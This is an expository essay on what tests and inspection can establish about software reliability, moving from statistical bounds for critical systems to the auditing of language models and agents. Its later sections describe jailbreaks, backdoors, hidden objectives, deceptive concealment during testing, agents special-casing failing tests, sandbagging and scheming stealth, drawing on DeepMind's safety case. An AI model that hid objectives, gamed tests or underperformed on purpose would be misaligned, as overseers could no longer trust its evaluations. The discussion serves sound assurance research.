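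People who cannot read a system's internals can try to infer how it works from its behaviour. Sloman thought this was no different in principle for computers than for people, since in both cases one can ask questions and set tests that give useful clues. He cited the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who gave children a wide variety of problems to test whether they had understood his method for finding the area of a parallelogram. A child who has only memorised what to do with one kind of drawing may get ten similar drawings right and then fail when someone turns the figure on its side.

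Variety helps with the prime formula too. Someone who has memorised only the first forty values cannot give $f(1000)$, which the rule shows is 1,001,041. But a right answer would not prove that a person uses the rule, since they might have memorised that value as well.

Sloman also pointed out that "in the same way" is ambiguous. Two people who both multiply with logarithms use the same method, but they use it differently if their logarithms have different bases. Such details can affect reliability. For example, two programs may add up a list of prices by the same method, one in decimal and the other in binary. Ordinary binary arithmetic cannot store 0.1 exactly, so the binary program may get 0.30000000000000004 when it adds 0.1 three times. A check that the total equals 0.3 would then fail.

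The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a more extreme case of similar behaviour with different internals. He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything people type to it. In his example, a large team of programmers goes through every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and stores in a machine all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and replies with that conversation's second sentence. When the person types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

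If the programmers have done their job, the machine will reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block nevertheless said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

This conclusion matters for intelligence but not for reliability. If the specification asks only for sensible replies during one hour, and every stored conversation is sensible, the machine always meets its specification, whether or not it thinks.

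What happens after the hour matters for reliability, because the machine's stored conversations run out and nobody could have predicted this from its earlier replies. Block considered the objection that a proper test should have no fixed length, and replied that people cannot go on for ever either, because they die. He accepted that people probably have an unlimited capacity in some idealised sense, and that the machine lacks it. But he added that this capacity can be described only by talking about the mechanisms inside people, which his opponents wanted to avoid. Similarly, if two systems behave alike for as long as the tests last, only knowledge of their internals can justify different predictions about what they will do next.

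Nobody could build the machine as described. Block estimated that it would need about $10^{1500}$ stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He did not see this as a problem, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a machine only has to be logically possible to refute such a claim. Engineers, however, care about machines that can exist. Even for Dijkstra's multiplier, a table of all the products would take up about 120,000 terabytes. Anyone who knows that a multiplier has less memory than this can rule out that it uses a plain table.

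Inspecting the internals of a table saves no work. Each entry is separate, so checking one gives no information about the next, and reading the whole table takes at least as many steps as testing every case. The adder made of 27 small circuits is different because it uses the same few parts for all its sums. The argument that a system's structure can be evidence of its reliability in untried cases therefore depends on the structure being much smaller than the range of cases.

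A small system may still rely partly on memory. Block suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine fairly few stored conversations with a set of tricks. He had in mind a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words such as "father" with stock phrases. Such a machine might do well in tests that resemble its stored conversations and badly in others.

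Block also described a man named Jones who plays two grandmasters at chess at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's moves in the second game and the second grandmaster's replies in the first. His moves are brilliant, and no number of games played this way would expose him. But he would fail if he had to play one grandmaster alone, and anyone who knew how he chose his moves could predict this without watching him play.

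## What a sample can establish about how often a system fails

Someone who watched Block's imaginary chess player through many pairs of games could predict quite well how he would score in further games arranged the same way, without learning how he chose his moves. Many people want only this kind of prediction from a software test. A firm that buys a payroll program may accept one wrong payslip in 100,000, whatever the cause, if a clerk can correct it.

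Musa and Ackerman made their case for statistical testing with such users in mind. As the acceptable failure rate falls, the cost of testing rises faster and faster, while the cost of repairs and warranty claims after delivery falls. They advised developers to choose the rate that minimizes the total cost over the program's life. In their models, reaching a rate of zero would take unlimited testing, so the best rate is always above zero. Testers then choose cases in proportion to the operational profile, so a kind of transaction that makes up a tenth of real use also makes up about a tenth of the tests.

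### The bound from a clean run

Suppose $n$ test cases, drawn independently from the operational profile, all pass. If the failure probability is $\theta$, each case passes with probability $1 - \theta$, so the chance that all of them pass is $(1 - \theta)^n$. For a program that fails in 1% of uses, the chance of 300 passes in a row is $0.99^{300}$, about 4.9%. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore reject a failure probability of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

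The 95% upper limit is the value of $\theta$ at which a clean run has a chance of exactly 5%. Solving $(1 - \theta)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$\theta_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so the limit at 99% confidence is about $4.6/n$.

Strictly, the 95% describes the method. If a program's failure probability is above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests will run without a failure. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. That interpretation also requires an assumption about how likely each failure probability was before the test. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally likely, $n + 1$ replaces $n$ and the limit hardly changes.

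The formula does not include the size of the input space, which is the best argument for sampling. An exhaustive test of Dijkstra's multiplier would have taken about 11,400 years. At the same speed, three million random multiplications would have taken one minute. If every result was correct, the test would have shown with 95% confidence that the circuit fails on no more than about one pair in a million, provided that programs use all pairs equally often.

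A program that makes no random choices can still have a failure probability. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain that the chance lies in which input comes next. They compare it to drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back, where every ball has a fixed colour but the next draw is random.

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how many times the system will be used. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the probability of failure may still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which could mean up to 300,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. If the multiplier ran continuously for ten years, it would carry out about 16 trillion multiplications, so a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 16 million wrong products.

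A test can also support a claim about a failure rate when the software fails a few times. In one of Musa and Ackerman's examples, a customer wants no more than about one failure in ten hours of computing time. Failures after 8 and 16 hours aren't enough to decide whether the software meets that requirement, but the third comes only after 62 hours, and the customer accepts the software.

Two field studies predicted failure rates well. Dennis Christenson of AT&T predicted two years of failures in telephone exchange software, using thirteen weeks of trial use and a model fitted to earlier releases. The predicted rate was at most 13% above the actual one. At Hewlett-Packard, engineers worked a new computer terminal so hard that it failed about 48,000 times as often as it did for customers. They applied this ratio to the test results for a second terminal and predicted a failure rate of 1.41%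 a year. The actual rate was 1.58%. Both predictions depended on experience with an earlier release or product, and both concerned failures common enough for customers to report.

### Rates too low to measure

Regulators ask for much lower rates when a failure could kill people. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* gives a limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for aircraft software, and one failure in 1,000 demands for the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. The aircraft limit comes from the aim of having no such failure in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. A hypothetical fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, would fly 90 million hours in total. At a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the fleet would have about a 9% chance of a catastrophic failure.

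Supporting the nuclear figure at 95% confidence requires about 3,000 demands without a failure. Supporting the aircraft figure at the same confidence requires about $3 \times 10^9$ failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated test times for a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers who accept a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, and a 1% risk of accepting one ten times worse, would have to wait for three failures. That would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies, and Butler and Finelli thought that the cost would rarely allow more than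 ten copies.

These times are so long partly because a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also considered a system that receives one input a month, where each test takes a tenth of a second. For the same failure probability over ten hours, the expected test time is 16 days. They added that such systems are not usually real-time, and that checking an answer often takes longer than computing it.

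Repairing faults as they turn up does not shorten the tests enough. A reliability-growth model is a formula that predicts a program's failure rate after its latest repair from earlier rates. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The model predicted that the program would reach the required level, about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, after 23 repairs. But testers must wait for each fault to cause a failure before they can repair it, and each fault is rarer than the one before. The wait for the twenty-third fault alone would be about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the last wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the model stays accurate far beyond the data.

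Another proposal is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in $10^{12}$ runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

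The likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of those and never on the others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 uses. If two versions fail independently on the hard inputs, they will fail together once in 10,000 uses. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give only once in a million.

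Separate versions can still be worth having. Littlewood and Rushby mention that the flight controls of Airbus aircraft have apparently had no critical failure where they use diverse software. But the benefit is hard to calculate for a particular system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed that the versions fail independently would claim a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

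Similar arithmetic applies to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, which has four safety integrity levels. Ladkin works out how much failure-free experience each level would take, both for functions that run on demand and for those that run continuously:

| Level | Failure probability per demand below | Clean demands (95% / 99%) | Failure probability per hour below | Clean hours (95% / 99%) |
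|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 / 46 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 / 460 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 / 4,600 | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million / 46 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 300 million / 460 million |

To demonstrate level 1 with 95% confidence, one machine would need to run for about 34 years. Level 4 would take about 34,000 years. Ten thousand machines already in service could accumulate the operating hours for level 4 in under three and a half years, if their records are good enough.

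The standard treats software failures as systematic rather than random, and recommends development methods for software instead of requiring it to meet these figures. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that a program inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it helps carry out. They know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately shown that a program meets such a requirement.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the mathematics of failure-free operation in another 1993 paper. They were concerned with limits on the reliability people can claim for a system, which may be much lower than the reliability it actually has. Butler and Finelli quote an earlier remark by Littlewood that even if a system had reached such a high reliability, nobody could be sure of it in an acceptable time.

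A Bayesian calculation gives an idea of how little a clean run promises about the future. If all failure probabilities were equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ clean trials the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is

$$\frac{n + 1}{n + m + 1}.$$

A system that has passed a long test without a failure has only about an even chance of completing the same number of uses again without one. For a 95% chance, the test has to be about nineteen times as long as the period of use that follows.

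Ladkin and Littlewood cite both 1993 papers for the view that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough for safety-critical software. Assessors usually also need to know about the software's design, though that knowledge is rarely if ever enough on its own either.

### What the bound assumes

Some developers want to calculate a safety level directly from their service records. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client with logs of about $10^8$ failure-free hours for an operating system, more than three times what level 3 requires at 95% confidence. They object that these hours are not independent trials. Because an operating system stores information as it runs, a whole run from start-up to shutdown counts as one trial. If each run lasted 1,000 hours, the client would have 100,000 trials. A reactor protection system that returns to the same initial state after every demand fits the assumption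 of independent trials much better.

Test cases can also depend on each other in a simpler way, when some are near-copies of others. Someone who takes 100 tax returns and makes 100 near-copies of each has 10,000 cases. If the copies of each return always pass or fail together, a test with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000.

The limit also applies only to the operational profile that the cases came from. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Service records usually leave this mode out, so a new user whose equipment occasionally sends that combination will see failures that the records gave no reason to expect. The software's surroundings matter as well. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors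 switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

A third assumption is that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Wright point out that when safety-critical software fails a test, developers commonly have to find and remove the fault. Someone must then decide how much failure-free testing the repaired program needs. Starting again from zero avoids counting tests of the old program, but it gives a bad program repeated chances to pass. Suppose a program must get through 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails on average once in 1,000 uses, its chance of passing is about 5%. If the repairs leave that rate unchanged and the developers start again after each failure, the chance that it passes by the fourteenth attempt is slightly more than half.

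The usual limit on the failure rate holds only if the tester notices every failure, including any that another failure hides. If the tester misses half of all failures at random, 10,000 apparently clean trials are compatible with a rate of 6 in 10,000, twice that limit. If the tester misses every failure of one kind, such as those caused by misreading the tax law, the tests set no limit on how often that kind occurs.

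### Why a few tests say more about a bridge

Engineers can learn more from one test of a bridge than from one test of a program, because a bridge's behaviour is continuous. A slightly heavier lorry makes it bend only slightly more. A bridge that safely carries 40 tonnes will normally carry 30, so a test with one heavy load also covers lighter ones. (People walking in step are one exception, since they can shake a bridge that would easily bear their weight.) Rushby's *Scientific Certification* gives the example of an aircraft wing, which must withstand 1.5 times the maximum expected load.

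Programs have no comparable margin. A tax program that is right for an income of 56,844 dollars may be wrong for 56,845, because a rule changes there and the programmer put the boundary in the wrong place. A program may also handle a return with twenty sources of income and fail on one with none, so passing a harder-looking case does not show that it will pass easier ones.

Rushby also stresses that software is "nothing but design". Physical parts wear out, often at rates engineers know from experience. If one hydraulic system on an aircraft fails, another can take over. A second copy of a program contains the same faults, so it will fail on the same input.

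The bound of $3/n$ limits only the total probability of the cases that fail. It does not require continuity, because it is not a prediction about any particular untried case. This is why a software tester may need thousands of random cases where a bridge engineer needs a few well-chosen loads.

Inspection can sometimes give a tester part of the engineer's advantage. For example, a tax program might apply percentages where it should look up the tax in the official table. Suppose someone proves from its code that the tax it computes never falls as income rises. If the program gives $2,789 on an income of $26,000 and $2,795 on $26,050, its answer for every income in between must lie between those two figures. The correct tax for all these incomes is $2,792, so the two tests and the proof together show that the program is never off by more than $3 in that range.

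### Combining tests with confidence in the structure

Suppose that an inspection gives an assessor 99% confidence that a system has no fault. The assessor has also run enough tests to believe that if there is a fault after all, it causes at most one failure in 1,000 uses. A system without a fault does not fail, so

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{fault}) \le 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001,$$

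or one in 100,000. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence by tests alone would take about 300,000 clean trials, whereas one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

This multiplication does not require independence, because the second figure is already the probability of failure given a fault. Strictly, that figure should be the average failure probability over all the faults the system may still have. Both figures must take all of the evidence into account, and the assessor should not treat a 95% limit as certain.

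If inspection supports a probability of at least 99% that a system contains no faults, the system has at least a 99% chance of getting through a million uses without a failure. A system with a constant 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each use has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing so. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives the need to assess whether a single system will go its whole life without failing as one reason to use probabilities of perfection, meaning probabilities that a system has no faults. The same need arises when the aim is to have no catastrophe in the life of an entire fleet.

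Littlewood and Rushby examined when assessors may multiply such figures for a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, and the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be "perfect", which Littlewood and Rushby use to mean that its design will never cause a critical failure.

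Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the probability of both channels failing on a demand is at most

$$p_A \times p_B.$$

If we make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does, the probability that both fail on a demand is the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The multiplication is valid because a channel's perfection does not change from one demand to the next, so a hard demand may make the complex channel fail but cannot make the simple one imperfect. Two ordinary failure rates can't be multiplied this way, because the same hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail.

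Assessors can estimate $p_A$ by random testing, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. For $p_B$ they rely mainly on analysis, including formal proofs. Tests of the simple channel help too, but a single failure disproves the claim that it is perfect.

The proof treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these may be linked. Someone who sees the complex channel fail may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then doubt the simple channel as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues make the stronger claim in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the two beliefs will not be independent.

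In an invented example, an assessor thinks it equally likely that the requirements were clear, in which case $p_A$ is 0.0002 and $p_B$ is 0.002, or confusing, in which case $p_A$ is 0.0018 and $p_B$ is 0.018. The correct figure is the average of the two products $p_A p_B$, which is 1.64 in 100,000. Multiplying the average of $p_A$, 0.001, by the average of $p_B$, 0.01, gives only 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors set aside a probability $C$ for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement, and assume that the system always fails if there is one. If nothing else links the assessors' beliefs, the limit becomes approximately

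$$C + P_A \times P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the averages. They propose 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for $C$. With averages of 0.001 and 0.01, the total is 2 in 100,000. Further tests of one channel or proofs about the other can reduce the product, but the total will never fall below $C$.

A single system needs a similar allowance for mistakes in the specification, because tests and an inspection based on the same specification can both miss them. If the chance of such a mistake in a rule that applies to every use is 1 in 1,000, that alone is a hundred times the 1 in 100,000 that the assessor calculated.

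## Learned systems and the dispute over what evidence is enough

When assessors claim that a protection system is probably free of faults, they rely on its designers having kept it simple enough to check. Engineers decide how a language model's layers of arithmetic fit together and what data to train it on, but training sets the weights, so nobody designs the model's inner workings to be simple enough to check.

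People can read those weights but find them hard to understand. One reason is superposition, which Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, list among the main obstacles. It means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to keep track of three topics. Training might give each topic its own pair of values:

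- topic A: (1, 0)
- topic B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- topic C: (−0.5, −0.87)

Someone who watches only the first neuron cannot tell B from C. If all three topics come up at once, the values add up to (0, 0), the same as if none had. The network's scheme works as long as the topics rarely occur together. A programmer would have used three named variables, but no document explains the network's scheme, and a real model has thousands of neurons in each layer.

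### What survives of the older arguments

Dijkstra's reason for distrusting tests applies even more strongly to language models. His multiplier had $2^{54}$ possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) has $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A single wrong answer still refutes the claim that the model is always right. The bound of $3/n$ on the failure rate also holds, because its derivation does not depend on how the system works.

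His remedy is harder to apply to a network, because it needs parts whose effects can be stated briefly. The proof about repeated addition is brief because the programmer meant $z$ to hold a running total. A network's arithmetic is as exact as a program's, so people can still try to prove things about it, but they have to discover what its parts do.

With ordinary software, testers can check that their tests have run every line and every branch. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that learned systems have no such coverage criteria. A standard network carries out the same multiplications whatever the input, so a single test runs every line of its code and shows almost nothing. Testers of learned systems also cannot rely on testing only the hardest cases, which is risky even with ordinary programs. Sifakis cites simulations of four open autopilots as evidence that a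 car may handle a complex intersection but go wrong in a simpler one.

Another difficulty is specifying which outputs are correct. Sifakis calls a system "technical" if a mathematical rule determines the correct outputs for each input, as it does for a chess program. Language models are not technical, because someone has to interpret their answers. People easily agree that "Paris" is the right answer when the question is the capital of France, but they agree less easily on whether an answer is fair, and Sifakis thinks that test results about fairness have no objective value.

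In the notation used earlier, nobody can write down $S(x)$, the set of allowed answers, for a word like "helpful" or "safe". This is a bigger problem for proofs than for samples, because a proof about every case needs a rule that covers every case, while a tester only has to judge the answers the model gave. But disagreement between markers limits what a sample can show. If two markers disagree about 2% of the answers, at least one of them is counting 1% or more as failures, so more testing cannot establish a failure rate of one in 1,000 that both accept.

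Sifakis's conclusion is too strong for narrower requirements. Seth and Sankarapu give the example of a model that refuses to provide detailed help with making biological weapons. People grading the replies will disagree about some borderline cases, but much less than they would about whether the model is safe.

### The case for evidence from internals

When Casper, Kolt and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), outside auditors of the leading models could, as far as the public knew, do little more than send queries and read the replies. The paper argued that auditors should also have white-box access, which would let them read weights and activations, train the model further, and compute gradients. A gradient shows how the output would change if each input number changed slightly. The paper also called for auditors to receive documents, training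 data and the developer's own test results.

Auditors who can only send queries have to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues argue that such guesses are unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's replies to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors with access to the model's gradients can search for bad inputs systematically. These searches often produce gibberish strings that no person would think to try, and some strings found on open models also worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Auditors who can train the model further can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

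Much of this is an argument for better testing. A successful gradient search produces an input that makes the model misbehave, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on it. If the search finds nothing, the auditors have learned more than they would from the same number of random tries, but they still cannot rule out a failure.

Casper and colleagues also make an argument closer to Dijkstra's. They point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, as the turnstile example also shows. Understanding the computation, however, could provide evidence that a failure does not exist. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model panders to users who reveal their politics. If the model's activations contained no information about whether a user was conservative or liberal, its answers could not depend on the user's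 politics.

An auditor who wants to show that a model doesn't represent a user's political views can show only that one classifier, trained on a particular set of conversations, failed to find them. A model that can follow a conversation about politics probably represents the user's views, so the auditor would still have to find out whether it uses them to pander. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

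A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that queries provide evidence about the actual system, work regardless of its internal design, and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. Casper and colleagues never proposed giving up queries, so the two papers differ mainly on when auditors need more than query access. To limit the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

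Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence of bias, robustness and the presence of an ability. They reject them as evidence that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that conceals such a property during testing produces the same results as a model without it.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the concealment being perfect. Let $H$ be the claim that a model has a hidden objective, and let $s$ be the chance that such a model gives itself away in any one test. If the tests are independent and a model without the objective always passes, then after $n$ clean tests

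$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times (1-s)^n.$$

Suppose that the probability of a hidden objective is 1% before testing, and that $s$ is the chance that a single test reveals the objective if it exists. If $s$ is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests reduce the probability to about 0.05%. If $s$ is zero, the probability stays at 1% however many tests the model passes. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is conclusive only if $s$ is zero. But nobody can measure $s$ for a model whose objectives are unknown, so a tester who relies on a nonzero $s$ has to justify the figure in some other way.

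They also surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks on AI. For each, they compared the access that its accepted evidence seems to require with the access that outside evaluators usually get. In each of the seven cases they discuss in detail, at least one claim required more access than evaluators usually get. They acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement and that they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts.

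Their remedy is to ask evaluators for three further kinds of evidence about a specific claim, such as the refusal to help with biological weapons:

- a probe that can tell from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal
- an experiment that disables parts of the network to find out which ones the refusals depend on
- a comparison showing that this structure appeared during safety training

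An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. For example, given one random prompt that calls for refusal and one that does not, the probe would have to rank the first higher at least 95% of the time. A verifier would repeat the analyses in a sealed computing environment, with a fixed limit on computation, and publish the results, including any failures. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments of this kind are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

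They take seriously the objection that a probe may work even if the model's safety does not depend on what the probe reads, so they want three kinds of evidence that agree. If the trial fails, they would have governments require developers to make less ambitious claims.

The trial is also limited by its own rules, which accept only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases. The claim that a system refuses to help with weapons qualifies, but the claim that it has no hidden objective does not. A successful trial would therefore still leave open how to establish the claims for which Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests fail. They say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators began to routinely catch hidden objectives without internal evidence, or if trials showed that internal evidence did no better than well-designed tests.

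### The case for better behavioural tests

*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues against judging agents only by whether they succeed. Agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps by using tools such as a web browser. Suppose two agents each repair a program so that it passes all its tests. One has fixed the cause of the fault, while the other has added a special case for each test that used to fail. Both count as successes, but only the first repair is likely to work on other inputs.

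They state the problem formally. Let $M$ be the score and $\phi$ the property that people care about, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ have

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B),$$

then the score does not identify the property. A good behavioural test adds a measure $B$, based on the agent's actions, that differs whenever $\phi$ differs. In the example, $B$ might describe the size and structure of the changes to the program. These tests go further than comparing a final answer with the correct one, but they still use only what the agent visibly does.

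Cherep and colleagues want researchers to develop automatic methods for inferring strategies from chains of actions. They also want controlled interventions, in which a tester changes one feature of the environment and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, an agent that handles complaints may satisfy every customer by offering an immediate refund. A tester can make the complaints more complicated and count the turns in each conversation. If the number of turns never changes, the agent is probably following a script.

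In an earlier study, the same group placed software between shopping agents and a website to alter prices, ratings and other cues. The agents were far more sensitive than people to all of these. Because the researchers had made these changes themselves, they could identify what caused the agents' choices without inspecting the models' internals. Wertheimer did much the same when he varied the problems he gave to children.

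Cherep and colleagues call the study of internals complementary to such tests, and accept that it can support strong claims about causes inside a system. But they say people find it hard to turn those claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold in many settings. They would use behavioural tests to find a pattern and then study the internals to explain how the model produces it. One lesson they take from research on animals is that when a behavioural test fails to detect a capacity, this does not show that the capacity is missing.

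Their formal definition is compatible with Seth and Sankarapu's argument. If a deceptive agent behaved exactly like an honest one in every environment a tester could build, no measure $B$ could distinguish them. The two papers differ over which properties matter most. An agent that writes special cases has no reason to hide them, and better tests will often expose it.

### The view that neither method is enough yet

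Sifakis agrees with Dijkstra that tests can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence. He writes that engineers can prove the absence of defects in traditional systems by verification, but that they have only tests for neural networks, because nobody can analyse the networks' internal structure in a meaningful way.

He also thinks that trust in AI systems depends on properties that behaviour does not reveal. One of his examples is dishonesty. An agent $x$ is dishonest if

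$$\text{says}(x, p) \wedge \text{knows}(x, \neg p),$$

which means that it asserts $p$ while knowing that $p$ is false. A listener can observe the assertion, but someone who wants to check the other half of the formula needs access to what the agent knows. Sifakis considers this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current systems. He proposes building agents around an explicit store of knowledge, goals and rules that people could examine, though he describes this as a possible way forward and not a proven solution. Until people can verify the properties that trust requires, he would not deploy AI where trust is essential.

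Like Dijkstra's remark, Sifakis's point about tests does not apply to claims about a failure rate. He does reject the number of simulated miles as evidence that a car is safe, but because nobody has shown how those miles correspond to real ones. This doubt is about the operational profile, and showing that the simulated miles were representative would remove it. His target for critical systems, about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, would still be too low to demonstrate by testing one machine.

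He is more pessimistic about inspecting internals than Seth and Sankarapu, who believe that probes can already support narrow claims. His view is a judgement about the current state of research, so new results could overturn it.

### A safety case and its reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of it by a team of six, which took about four person-months.

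DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Its evidence was the model's poor performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

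Barrett and colleagues developed three counter-cases, or arguments that the conclusion does not follow, one of which concerns the tests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Two others were weak evidence against it, including one in which models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

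For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

In this counter-case, the reviewers also argue more generally against relying on black-box tests. They write that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet a failure probability of around $10^{-9}$, and that no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing alone. Tests of stealth also go out of date, because a sufficiently stealthy model would pass them. And a test that records whether a model edited a file cannot show whether a model that did nothing was aware of its situation. The reviewers criticise DeepMind for not examining the model's internals.

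The point about $10^{-9}$ is correct for a failure rate measured by tests alone, but DeepMind claimed that the model lacked an ability. An assessor could estimate the risk by multiplying the probability that the model has the ability by the probability that a model with the ability would cause harm, as with a protection system that may be perfect. The tests would need to support only the first probability, though weak evidence cannot justify a very low value for it.

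DeepMind also reasoned that ordinary human oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers reply that people have caused great damage without hiding anything. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but they cite an estimate that the CrowdStrike failure cost Britain alone $2 billion or more. They add that AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can check.

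The remaining objection is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Developers keep updating their models, and a test of one version does not show how the next will behave. A model used inside the company might tamper with the software that tests it, and commercial pressure might lead managers to relax oversight. Most of these concerns apply equally to evidence from internals, since a probe's results for one version may not hold for the next.

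DeepMind had acknowledged several of these doubts in its paper, including sandbagging and the possibility that AI agents would get weaker oversight than employees, but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

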